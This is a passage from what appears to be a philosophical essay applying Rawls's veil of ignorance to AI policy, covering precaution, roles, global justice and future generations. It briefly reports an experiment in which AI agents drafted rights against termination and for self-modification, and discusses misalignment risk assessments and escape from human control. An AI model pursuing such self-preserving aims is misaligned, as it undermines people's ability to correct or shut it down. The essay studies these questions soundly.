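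The claim that there is little to gain is much more doubtful. Rawls's condition concerns gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. AI's recent proofs in pure mathematics are gains of this kind, since people can live decently without them. But AI also helps some people who have very little. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a typical year's progress. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may do less for those furthest behind. Even so, a decent minimum is supposed to include basic education.

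The parties can be cautious without giving up AI altogether, so the relevant gain is only what they would lose by taking a particular precaution. The pupils in Sierra Leone used a tutor that already exists, and a rule for much more capable systems would not take it away. Gardiner similarly counted the cost of reducing emissions, not the value of everything people do with energy. The parties may therefore lose little by delaying the most capable systems until outsiders have tested them, but they would lose a great deal by banning AI. The case for delay is weaker if the most capable systems are also the most likely to produce new medicines.

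### Objections to precaution

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes the philosopher Neil Manson's objection to any principle that demands precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Manson compares such a principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. But God might instead punish people who believe for that reason, and precautions might likewise cause a catastrophe. For example, if careful AI developers stop, careless ones may take the lead, or a pandemic may arrive before the AI that could have helped contain it.

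Gardiner's limit to realistic outcomes lets the parties ignore the god who punishes prudent believers, since nobody has any evidence of one. They still have to consider the careless developers, because a country that paused alone might well fall behind one that did not. The parties therefore have to compare two realistic dangers.

Even cautious decision rules can disagree about such a comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would harm animals that drink the water in any case. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, these are the possible results:

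| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because its worst result, −12, is better than the worst result of adding iron, −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding iron falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule favors adding iron. A costly pause in AI development could also work, be unnecessary or fail, so telling the parties to be cautious does not settle whether they should pause.

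A different worry is that considering remote possibilities would make any choice impossible. Sunstein argued that a very strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including the regulations it demands, because every course of action carries some risk. Defenders reply that the principle applies only to threats that reach a minimum level of plausibility. Hopster accepts that people need less evidence to act against a worse catastrophe, but only once the threat has reached that minimum. Otherwise someone could justify any precaution by inventing a terrible enough catastrophe.

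Turner and Hartzell point out that the minimum is hard to set. If it is too high, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. There is probably no precise line, but a designer could require a mechanism that researchers in the field take seriously and some observations that fit it.

Delay can also cause deaths. Turner and Hartzell mention the argument that genetically modified crops could relieve hunger in poor countries, and AI may bring similar benefits in medicine. Suppose a two-year delay causes a million deaths and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. On average, the delay saves lives if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. An opponent of the delay might reply that it would not lower the chance, or would raise it. That is a disagreement about whether the precaution works, and the parties cannot settle it by being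 more cautious.

Even parties who do not mind taking risks have some reason to wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible option has extra value when people expect to learn more later. A country that leaves a rainforest standing can still cut it down next year, but it cannot easily restore a forest it has cleared. Developers who delay a dangerous system can likewise build it later. However, the delay is irreversible for anyone who dies while waiting, so this argument favours short delays that people use to learn something.

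The parties can also know how regulators have behaved. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Daniel Steel found that delays in responding to threats have often led to serious and lasting harm. He also found that many supposed cases of excessive caution had involved no regulation at all, and that most of the rest had involved minor, easily reversible measures, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This gives the parties a reason to correct for delay. It is weaker evidence about precautions that hold back a technology with large benefits, because measures like warning labels restrict very little.

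### What the parties could know today

Current evidence is more reassuring about today's AI systems than about future ones. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. More than a hundred experts wrote the report, with computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and support from some thirty governments.

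In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (having aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

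Experts disagree much more about the long run. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The survey is old for this field, and people who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects on society, so the results are better evidence that researchers disagree than of how large the risk is.

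Rawls's distinction between scientific laws and facts about one's own society helps sort this information. METR's judgement is about one company's models in one summer. Legislators need it, but parties choosing general principles do not. The parties should know that a system that is safe mainly because it is weak may become dangerous as it improves, since this would be true in any society that built such systems.

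Percentage estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are harder to classify because they reflect personal judgement, and two experts with the same evidence can give very different figures. No single estimate is accepted widely enough by scientists to count as a general fact, but the parties can know that experts disagree, as they can with forecasts about office work.

### A range or nothing

The designer could report the disagreement as a range. Hopster discusses a catastrophe whose probability lies between 0.001% and 10%, and argues that people should focus on the upper end if the whole range is realistic. Planning for the most plausible figure would be reckless, like going without fire insurance where wildfires are becoming more common.

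Whether this range matters depends on what the parties could gain. The table compares the expected utility of the fast policy at each end of the range with that of two versions of the slow policy.

| Level under the slow policy | Fast policy at 0.001% | Fast policy at 10% | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99.999 | 90 | Fast at both ends |
| 95 | 99.999 | 90 | Fast at 0.001%, slow at 10% |

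If the slow policy gives everyone only 60, parties who maximise expected utility will choose the fast policy even at the upper end of the range. If it gives everyone 95, their choice depends on which estimate is right, and they will choose the slow policy if they focus on the upper end. A range alone does not make the parties cautious. They also need to know how much they would give up by being cautious, and to decide whether any gain could compensate for extinction. The economist Jonathan Aldred thinks that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, in which case neither row of the table determines which policy they should choose.

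The parties should also know how reliable the estimates are. Suppose an analysis puts the risk from a system at 1 in a million, but the analysis has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 10. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the original figure. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report are therefore a reason to take the danger more seriously, even though METR's best guess was that the risk is low.

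If the designer gives the parties no figures, nobody can sway them with an alarming or soothing estimate, but they would have to treat a chance of 1 in 100,000 like a chance of 1 in 10. Without probabilities, they would probably fall back on maximin, and the designer would have decided the result by withholding information. Parfit's objection to Rawls's veil would also apply, because the parties could know a range of estimates without being able to use it to favour themselves.

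A range has its own weakness, because whoever selects the experts also determines its ends. One forecaster who feels certain of disaster could push the upper end close to 100%. The designer should therefore include an estimate only if it comes with reasons that the parties can examine. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose work Vredenburgh discusses, suggest one way to organise these reasons. They start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then consider the ways humanity might be saved. The parties could ask which of these ways each principle makes more likely, without having to agree on a percentage.

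If the parties are choosing general principles, it seems best to tell them that a catastrophe is a realistic possibility, how it might come about, and that serious estimates of its probability range from negligible to more than 1 in 10. They would then have good reason to require stronger evidence of safety as systems become more capable. Under such a principle, a developer whose models are safe mainly because they are weak would need other evidence of safety before making them more capable.

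## Whether the parties know their role as developer, user or bystander

A catastrophe could harm everybody, but most rules for AI help some people at the expense of others, depending on their connection to the technology. Developers build and sell AI systems, and users choose to use them. The systems also affect bystanders who haven't chosen to use them, such as pedestrians near a driverless car.

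A party's own role is the clearest example of a fact to hide. A party who knew they represented a developer could favour developers, so the fact fails the first of the four tests. It also does not help the parties compare principles. To do that, they need to know that some people develop AI and how each principle would affect those people, but not whether they represent one of them.

### What each role would favour

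People in different roles disagree most visibly about liability, disclosure and release. Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. Disclosure rules determine what people must reveal about a system, and release rules determine when a developer may offer a new model and to whom. The table shows what four people would probably want if they knew their roles.

| Role | Liability | Disclosure | Release |
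|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pays only for carelessness, up to a limit | As little as possible to rivals | As soon as the model is ready to sell |
| User | The developer pays, unless prices rise too much | Known faults, and what happens to users' data | Early and cheap |
| Worker who has lost a job to AI | Heavy, because this makes automation more expensive | Employers' plans to automate | Slow enough to find other work |
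| Non-user | Somebody with enough money always pays | Whether AI is judging or recording them | Only after thorough testing |

There are exceptions. A large developer may welcome strict release rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and a worker who has lost a job may want early access to a model to start a business. But they too judge the rule by what it would do for them.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes two ways to arrange liability for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf). Under strict liability, developers or owners pay for harm even if they were not careless. Alternatively, an agent could own resources and use them to meet its own legal responsibilities. A developer has reason to prefer the second arrangement, because if an agent with £1,000 does £1 million of damage, the victim gets almost nothing and the developer keeps the profits. A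 party who might represent the victim would accept this arrangement only if each agent had to carry enough insurance.

Suppose that AI-driven delivery vehicles injure ten pedestrians a year, at a cost of £1 million each, and that a million customers use the service. If the developer has to compensate the pedestrians and passes on the cost, each customer pays £10 more a year. A customer who lives far from the delivery routes might well object. Parties who do not know their roles have to compare a loss of £10 with a loss of £1 million, and they would choose compensation under maximin. They would also choose it if they knew the odds, since £10 makes little difference to anyone and £1 million would ruin most people, so hiding their roles is enough to settle this question.

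People who write rules for AI often think first of those in roles close to their own. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines files of instructions that open-source programmers write for AI coding agents. Where these files deal with accountability, 77% mention the developers who work with the agent, as do 53% where they deal with transparency. The people who will eventually use the software are prominent only under fairness, at 63%, and very few of the rules concern society or the environment. Instructions for a programmer's assistant will naturally be about programmers, so this focus need not be selfish. But a well-meaning committee of developers could overlook bystanders in the same way.

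The parties do not need to know their own roles to consider what developers deserve. This is a reply to the objection that a role is unlike race or social class, because people choose to become developers and may deserve a reward for what they build. The parties can know that building AI takes years of work and that some projects fail, and they can consider a principle that rewards the people who succeed. If the principle is good, they can see why without representing a developer. Developers also know more than most people about how their systems fail, so the designer should give all the parties that knowledge as general facts.

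### Hiding which roles exist

The parties should still know that developers, users and bystanders exist. If they knew only about developers and users, they would probably let the two settle the terms of a face-recognition doorbell between them. The manufacturer would explain what the doorbell records, and the householder would agree or buy another one. If the parties also know that the doorbell records everyone who walks past, they can see that the householder's agreement does not cover the neighbours. Without that fact, they cannot see the difference between a rule based on users' consent and one that protects everybody.

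The list of roles can still presuppose arrangements that ought to be judged by the principles. "Developer" suggests a private company, though a university or a state could do the same work. A designer can avoid this by describing roles in general terms, such as those who decide how a system behaves, those who use it, those it assesses, and those it affects in other ways. Some roles will exist only under some principles, so the parties need to know which roles each principle would create. For example, if a principle forbids private ownership of the most capable systems, nobody will be a shareholder in one.

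Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a veil that hides a person's position but not the list of positions. In five online studies, 2,508 participants joined four-player games in which some players harvested trees from dense fields and others from sparse ones. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant should follow a principle of helping the worst-off players or one of maximising the total harvest by helping those with dense fields. Everyone knew what the positions were and whom each principle would help, but one group chose before learning their own field and the other chose afterwards. A chart in Gabriel and McKee's (2023) summary of the research, *How can we build human values into AI?*, shows almost 75% of the people behind the veil choosing to help the worst-off. The chart's description gives two incompatible figures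 for the other group, almost 25% and about half the first group's share. The original paper reports odds, meaning the number who chose to help the worst-off divided by the number who did not. These were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study, and between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. In the fifth, participants saw only bar charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect.

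These results are good evidence that people favour themselves less when they do not know which choice would benefit them. The studies did not test what would happen if participants also did not know how dense the fields were, because both groups had that information. Nobody in the game owned the assistant, lost work to it or stood outside the group, so the studies provide little evidence about developers and bystanders. Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total, which had done well in earlier experiments.

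It is also unclear why the veil had this effect. Weidinger and colleagues think it made people consider fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for about 7%. But they gave their reasons after choosing, and people often describe a cautious choice in more flattering terms, such as fairness. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were computer programs, so there was nobody else to treat fairly, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) surveys earlier experiments and finds that people choose differently behind a veil than as a planner deciding for others. A designer should therefore be careful about treating choices made behind a veil as people's opinions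 about justice.

### Who belongs on the list

In the harvesting game, the researchers decided who the players were. For most AI systems, it is harder to say whose positions the parties should consider. For example, some courts use software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Researchers who study its fairness usually divide the people it assesses into four groups: those rightly or wrongly classified as dangerous, and those rightly or wrongly classified as safe. But the software also affects people it doesn't assess. Some may become victims of crime, taxpayers pay for unnecessary imprisonment, and all citizens have an interest in courts they can trust.

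Leaving these people out changes the result. Suppose one setting of the software would release 900 of 1,000 prisoners, who would go on to injure 90 people, and another would release 600, who would injure 20. Parties who could only be prisoners would choose the first setting, because none of them would gain from keeping a dangerous person in prison. Parties who might also be victims have to weigh the freedom of 300 more prisoners against injuries to 70 more people. They might still choose the first setting, but they would have a reason to look for a third, or to pay for better supervision after release.

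Once the list includes victims, it is not obvious who else belongs on it. Software that recommends books affects authors and publishers as well as readers. Software that selects job applicants affects their future colleagues and the company's customers. Rawls did not face this problem within a single society, because the constitution and the economic system affect everyone who lives there.

A reasonable rule is to include any group whose lives would differ noticeably depending on which candidate principle is chosen. The designer has to list the principles first, then judge who is affected before the parties begin, so a developer who sets up the choice could leave out groups that should be included. Including doubtful cases is therefore safer. Adding a group that is equally well off under every principle will seldom change the parties' choice, but omitting one that stands to lose a great deal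 can change it completely. If the designer reveals odds, they should be the odds of being each person, because equal odds for each role would give a few thousand developers as much weight as billions of users.

### Who counts as least advantaged

Principles that give priority to the worst-off also require the parties to know which position is worst. The earlier insurance case shows why this is difficult. Everyone pays a £500 premium, some people lose £100,000, and software decides whose claims are valid.

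| Position | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no claim and has no loss | −£500 | £0 |
| Valid claim, paid | −£500 | −£100,000 |
| Valid claim, wrongly refused | −£100,500 | −£100,000 |
| False claim, refused | −£500 | £0 |
| False claim, wrongly paid | +£99,500 | £0 |

If the people whose claims were wrongly refused are the least advantaged group, the difference principle seems to forbid insurance, as maximin did. This cannot be right, because these people bought insurance to avoid a small risk of losing £100,000, and most would buy it again.

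The parties could leave the people the software wrongly refuses out of the comparison. Everyone else who deals honestly with the insurer ends up £500 poorer, which they prefer to the risk of going uninsured, so insurance becomes acceptable. But this excludes the people who most need protection, and parties who ignored wrongful refusals would have no reason to limit them.

It is better to define the groups by circumstances that exist before anyone makes a claim. Rawls identified the least advantaged by their family and class origins, their natural abilities and their luck in life. Suppose each person has a 1 in 200 chance of a loss, and the software wrongly refuses 1 valid claim in 1,000 for most people but 1 in 10 for people with an uncommon disability. Insurance then reduces the chance of an uncompensated loss to 1 in 200,000 for most people and 1 in 2,000 for people with the disability.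 People with the disability are still much better off with insurance, so there is no reason to abolish it. But they pay the same premium for less protection, which gives the parties a reason to prefer software that makes fewer mistakes about them. This comparison uses error rates, so it belongs at the stage where people choose particular systems.

Rawls also restricted the comparison to people within the normal range of circumstances. He worried that thinking about people very distant from us, whose fate arouses pity and anxiety, would distort our judgment. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that he postponed the question of people who lack the usual capacities, and that several philosophers have criticised him for it. The restriction is dangerous when choosing principles for AI, because people with severe disabilities may depend on AI more than anyone else and suffer more from its mistakes.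 The parties can ignore freak accidents and still consider whole groups of people whose circumstances fall outside the normal range.

The people who lose most from AI are not always the least advantaged. Suppose a translator's income falls from £60,000 to £30,000 because of AI, while a cleaner earns £18,000 before and after. The difference principle gives priority to the cleaner. A developer's fund for displaced professionals might therefore help people who have lost a lot without helping the worst-off. The parties could choose to compensate the translator as well, perhaps because people need to be able to plan their lives, but that would require a separate principle.

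### People in other countries

Rawls designed the original position for a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on international justice, he did not extend the difference principle to the whole world. Many philosophers think he should have. AI makes the question hard to avoid because the same few models can serve or harm people in almost every country.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London developed in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties. A party who knew they represented a Chamberlen might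 vote for secrecy, but one who might represent any woman in a difficult labour would want other doctors to have the forceps as soon as possible. The second party could still let inventors profit for a limited time if this led to more inventions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how best to preserve that incentive.

Including people abroad can change who has priority. Suppose an AI health service could raise the worst-off group in a rich country from level 40 to level 45, or the worst-off group in a poor country from 5 to 10. Parties who apply the difference principle to both countries would help the group in the poor country, while those who consider only the rich country would help the group there. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, and two billion people lack internet access, so a free chatbot would not help many of the people who have least. Parties who might be among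 them would probably want power supplies and internet connections before a better chatbot.

The arguments for a global list do not all support a principle this strong. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with human rights, which entitle everyone to essential goods such as food, healthcare and education. They accept that this argument weakens as people's basic needs are met and eventually no longer applies. By itself, it supports a guaranteed minimum worldwide, but not a duty to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Their other four arguments are based on beneficence, the luck of where people are born, humanity's shared creation of knowledge, and the injustice of global economic rules. The last two come closest to Rawls's idea of a cooperative venture, because people who contribute to a common stock of knowledge, or have to live under common rules, have some claim to the results.

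Someone who rejects all of these arguments should still put people abroad on the list when the parties discuss safety. If a developer's model disables their hospital, they have a complaint even if they don't share an economy with the developer. Parties who might live in any country would want victims to be able to claim compensation across borders, and they would not leave decisions about release entirely to the country where the developer has its offices. The designer could therefore use a worldwide list for liability and release even if the parties settle the distribution of benefits country by country.

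### AI systems

It is much less clear that an AI system could occupy a position on the list. In his later work, Rawls counts anyone with two moral powers as a person. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for an idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If they are right, a future AI system could be a person in Rawls's sense without being sentient.

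An AI system with aims but no feelings would be easier to place behind Rawls's veil than behind Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's chooser imagines living each person's life and asks how well it goes. If well-being depends on feelings, the chooser would have nothing to imagine in the system's case. Rawls's parties compare primary goods, so they could ask whether the system has liberties and resources to pursue its aims without asking what it feels, although its primary goods might differ from ours.

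Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set out four responses. We could add sentience to the definition of a person, give up the definition, grant such systems the same rights as humans, or accept them as persons and work out new terms for living together. They tentatively favour the last. They reject a sentience requirement partly because nobody can verify sentience to everyone's satisfaction. They also argue that if rights depended on degrees of sentience, a human who felt little pleasure or pain would have fewer rights than other people, which would be appalling. This is a strong objection to ranking people by how much they feel, but it is less persuasive as a reply to someone who thinks that a being with no experiences has nothing at stake.

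The effect of including AI systems depends heavily on the principle. Under average utilitarianism, they could outnumber humans so heavily that they largely determine the average. Suppose eight billion humans live at level 60 and 72 billion AI systems at level 90. The average is 87, and it would rise to 90 if there were no humans, so the principle could favor replacing people with machines. This calculation leaves humans out of the average once they are gone, but a party who might be one of them would count an early death as a loss. That would make replacement harder to justify, though a large enough gain for the machines could still outweigh the loss.

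Copying does not have this effect under maximin, which does not depend on how many are badly off. But one very badly off AI system could take priority over every human being, and anyone able to build such systems could then redirect a society's resources by building a miserable one. Under equal liberty, if a system has the rights of a person, switching it off may wrong it, so the parties would find it harder to agree that humans should always be able to shut down a dangerous machine.

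Leaving AI systems off the list of possible positions is not neutral either. Humans who use the veil of ignorance rarely consider that they might turn out to be an animal, such as a cow. Powerful AI systems that drew up their own list might leave humans off it for similar reasons, and we could hardly call that unfair if we had left them off ours.

At present there is a good case for leaving AI systems off the list. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), current systems matter morally in their own right only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet the theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. This could change within the lifetime of the principles, so the designer should also run the choice with AI systems on the list. The parties might then choose quite different principles, such as those about sharing income among humans, and it would be useful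 to know which ones change before anybody builds a system with a serious claim to be a person.

### People who do not know their own future

Real people know their present roles but may not know their future ones. Some writers argue that AI is therefore already putting us behind something like a veil of ignorance. If AI changes the economy radically, a lawyer's salary today is a poor guide to what they will earn in thirty years. The more change the lawyer expects, the stronger their selfish reason to make very different positions tolerable, since they should take more seriously the chance of ending up in one.

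This argument has some appeal because it does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. But people are not equally uncertain. An investor who owns shares in every large AI company does not need to know which one will succeed, but a translator cannot hedge by training for twenty professions.

Suppose that people who do well out of AI will live at level 100 and everyone else at level 10, and that a tax could change these levels to 75 and 40. The table shows what a shareholder and a translator can expect.

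| | Chance of doing well | Expected level without the tax | Expected level with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 90% | 91 | 71.5 |
| Translator | 30% | 37 | 50.5 |

Neither of them knows how things will turn out, but they know enough to disagree. The shareholder would support the tax only if the chance of doing well fell below about 55%. It could fall that low, since AI could upset the value of shares and property as well as wages, and some wealthy people worry about losing their position. Still, the people with the most influence over AI companies often have the most reason to expect to gain.

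Even complete uncertainty about the future would not make people impartial about the present. A lawyer in London may fear becoming poor, but knows they will never be a child in a village without electricity. People who are old or seriously ill may also know quite well what AI can do for them in the time they have left. Uncertainty about the future gives many people a reason to support a safety net in their own country, but not the same reason to care about everyone a veil would make them consider.

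Some people will later learn that the agreement costs them money, whatever its terms. Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field after the game and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off and benefited from it, but would now do better under the other principle. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. This comparison somewhat overstates the veil's effect, because people who knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help poor fields simply because it paid, and would then have had reason to switch when they got a better one. The second choice was also hypothetical, and the largest harvesting bonus in the first study was only £1.50, so a shareholder with a fortune at stake might be less likely to keep to an earlier agreement.

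### Language models as choosers

Neuman suggests that a language model might come closer than a person to Rawls's chooser. This also applies to roles, because a model owns no property, has no job to lose, and has learned from text by people in a great many positions. Neuman calls the possible result a "view from everywhere". In the abstract, Neuman promises data comparing the judgments of humans, base models (trained only to predict text) and models with further training. The paper contains no results, so the idea remains a hypothesis, but Neuman proposes some useful ways to test it.

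In one test, researchers ask a model about a policy without giving it a role, then as an employer, as a worker, and as someone who does not know which they will be. They also vary whether it has an equal chance of being each person, since that might change even a perfectly impartial model's answer. Another test uses invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes and risks. If the model's answer changes when researchers replace these names with those of real groups, the model is responding to learned associations and not just the stated facts. Researchers could use the same method for disputes about AI, by describing a liability dispute between Orins and Belans and then revealing that the Orins are developers.

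A model that passed these tests might still not be reasoning impartially. Neuman points out that similar answers could come from averaging the opinions in its training text, from copying the outlook of educated English-speaking professionals, or from training that rewards fair-sounding answers. Comparing a base model with later versions would help separate these explanations. For example, if concern for the worst-off appeared only after further training, it would probably reflect the developer's choices more than humanity's.

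*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that models combine everyone's outlook. It compared models with people who had answered an international survey of values. Most of the leading models were closest to a type of person who made up only 10.5% of respondents. Closed models were on average 87% further from the human average than people typically are from one another, and open models were 43% further. The models' values therefore look, at present, more like those of an unusual minority. This does not prove that their values are bad, since a minority can be right about justice.

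In the experiment described in *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents drafted a constitution that included freedom from arbitrary termination, a guaranteed minimum of computing resources and a right to modify themselves. One would expect much the same protections from a party who knew they represented an AI system. The drafts differed greatly between models and between runs, so a designer who relied on one draft could get a result that the next run would contradict.

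Language models have a further disadvantage as judges of rules for AI, because the companies that make them have a stake in those rules. A developer could train a model, deliberately or by accident, to favour weak liability, and outsiders might struggle to tell. Neuman adds that AI agents with lasting goals may acquire a stake of their own, in which case a veil would have to hide whether the chooser is human or artificial.

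Neuman concludes that models should advise and not decide, and warns that a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. Models can still help draw up the list of roles, where the main danger is leaving someone out. A designer could ask several models whom a draft rule would affect, and then ask people in those groups whether the models had described their situation accurately.

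## Whether the parties know their generation

Many of the people AI will affect have not been born yet, so they cannot vote, sue or answer a survey. Rawls tried to protect future generations by not letting the parties know which generation they belong to. But the parties know they are all alive at the same time, an arrangement Rawls called the present time of entry.

Rawls admitted that the veil does not make this choice fair, because the parties can favour their own generation without knowing which one it is.

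### Why contemporaries would save nothing

Saving here means consuming less than one could so that later people inherit things such as better schools, machines and knowledge. Suppose saving costs a generation 2 units of income, and a generation gains 5 units if its predecessors saved.

| | Earlier generations saved | Earlier generations did not save |
|---|---|---|
| This generation saves | 13 | 8 |
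| This generation does not save | 15 | 10 |

The parties are 2 units better off if they don't save, whatever earlier generations did, and nothing they decide can change the past. So they save nothing. If every generation reasons this way, each ends up with 10 units, although all except the first could have had 13.

The difference principle does not ensure that the parties save for the next generation. Tremmel (2013) points out that they could support the least advantaged members of their own generation by not saving. Attas observes in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* that earlier generations also cannot improve their own situation by cooperating with later ones.

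### Two repairs

In 1971 Rawls changed what the parties care about by treating them as heads of families who want their descendants to do well, which gives each of them a reason to save. Susan Okin objected that heads of families would be men, leaving wives without a representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the parties do not know their sex.

Jane English had a more basic objection, which Picchio (2024) discusses in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*. Rawls was supposed to justify saving for later people, but he assumed concern for them in his premises. One could derive a duty to almost anything this way, for example to animals by assuming that the parties love them. Brian Barry, whom Picchio also cites, was among the critics who thought the problem lay in the whole contract tradition. If justice depends on cooperation for mutual benefit, it is hard to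 see how people who can never benefit us could have claims of justice against us.

Concern for family also weakens over successive generations. A parent may care a great deal about grandchildren and hardly at all about strangers living in 2300, but an AI system that gave one group permanent power would harm those strangers too.

Rawls later dropped the assumption about families and instead required the parties to choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. English had proposed a similar solution in the 1970s. Rawls's requirement leaves only two cells of the table. The parties have 13 if every generation saves and 10 if none does, so they would now choose to save.

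The parties' choice still cannot affect the past, so it is not obvious why they may ignore the other two cells. English's answer was that they are choosing principles for a society in which everyone complies, so they should assume that earlier generations complied too. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses decision theory to explain this in *The good news about just saving*. According to causal decision theory, people should choose the option that would cause the best results. According to evidential decision theory, they should choose the option they would most like to learn that they will choose. A party who chooses saving does not cause earlier people to have saved, but does get good evidence that they did.

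Mogensen argues that followers of Rawls already rely on evidential reasoning. Each party ignores the possibility of disagreement because the others are in the same position and will choose the same principles. But one party's choice doesn't cause the others' choices, so it can only be evidence about them. This makes the second repair seem less like something invented just to deal with savings, although people who reject evidential decision theory will still want a different explanation.

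One generation has to save without inheriting any savings. Picchio uses these numbers for the general level of income and wealth:

| | First generation | Second | Third | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's savings principle | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Kenneth Arrow pointed out that parties who use maximin will refuse to save, because the worst outcome is 2 if they don't save and 1 if they do. Picchio proposes that they instead use maximax, which selects the option with the best possible outcome. Picchio considers this reasonable when nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is much to gain, and no outcome is unacceptable.

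Maximax is as extreme as maximin, since it ignores everything except the best case, and the parties do not need it to choose saving. If they had an equal chance of being in each column, saving would have an expected value of 3.5, compared with 2 for not saving. Even under Buchak's cautious rule, with r(p) = p², saving would be worth about 2.6. Rawls's parties cannot calculate these odds exactly because they do not know how many generations there will be. But they do know that only one generation is the first, and that it gives up fairly little.

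### How much saving is enough

Rawls never gave an exact rate of saving, but his just savings principle describes two stages. While a society is building just institutions, each generation must add to what it inherited, and a richer generation must save a larger share because saving burdens it less. Once just institutions are firmly established and people can actually exercise their basic liberties, the required net saving falls to zero. People must still maintain what they have and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, leave their successors at least the equivalent of what they received.

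Saving may stop at that point because, for Rawls, its purpose is to make just institutions possible. He thought a good society did not have to be very rich, and he was willing to accept John Stuart Mill's idea of a society that stops growing. Some utilitarian theories demand far more saving. Mogensen mentions a model of Arrow's in which the best policy for all generations together requires people to save at least two-thirds of what they produce.

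The savings principle takes priority over the difference principle. A government may not let its courts and schools decay in order to raise the incomes of today's poorest people, because later generations need those institutions.

Picchio thinks the parties would demand more, since they want as large a share of primary goods as possible. They would prefer a principle under which every generation leaves the next one richer, even after just institutions are secure. But maximax would also support a principle that kept every generation at level 1 so that the last could be extremely rich. Picchio excludes this by arguing that the parties cannot imagine being the last generation, because they think of society as continuing indefinitely. If a generation were known to be the last, for example because an asteroid was approaching, Rawls's theory would need to be radically revised or replaced.

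This answer does not work well for AI, because parties who know that a catastrophe is realistically possible can easily imagine a last generation. Rejecting maximax would be simpler. If Rawls is right that people with secure liberties and a decent income have less need for more, the parties also have no strong reason to require endless growth.

A rich country with secure institutions would therefore owe later people working courts, elections that can remove a government, and enough control over AI systems to keep both going. It would not owe them the fastest possible progress in AI. A poorer country that is still building its schools and courts might have a duty to invest in AI if this were the cheapest way to build them. The just savings principle doesn't set a population target in either case, so a just society of one billion people can satisfy it as well as one of a hundred billion.

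### Representing every generation

Giving every generation a place in the original position would protect later people more directly. Rawls rejected this because an assembly of everyone who will ever live would "stretch fantasy too far". Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, finds this objection somewhat arbitrary, since an assembly of everyone now alive is a fantasy too.

A more serious difficulty is that the choice affects who will exist. Suppose a pause in AI development leads a programmer to stay in Leeds instead of moving to California. She has children with a different partner than she would have in California, and those children change the lives of everyone they meet. After enough generations, pausing and not pausing may lead to populations with nobody in common, so it is unclear whom the designer should include as parties.

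If the designer invites everyone who might possibly exist, the parties will care a great deal about being born at all. Suppose there are 100 billion possible people, and never existing counts as 0:

| Policy | People who exist | Their level | Expected level for a possible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller population | 10 billion | 60 | 6 |
| Larger population | 40 billion | 20 | 8 |

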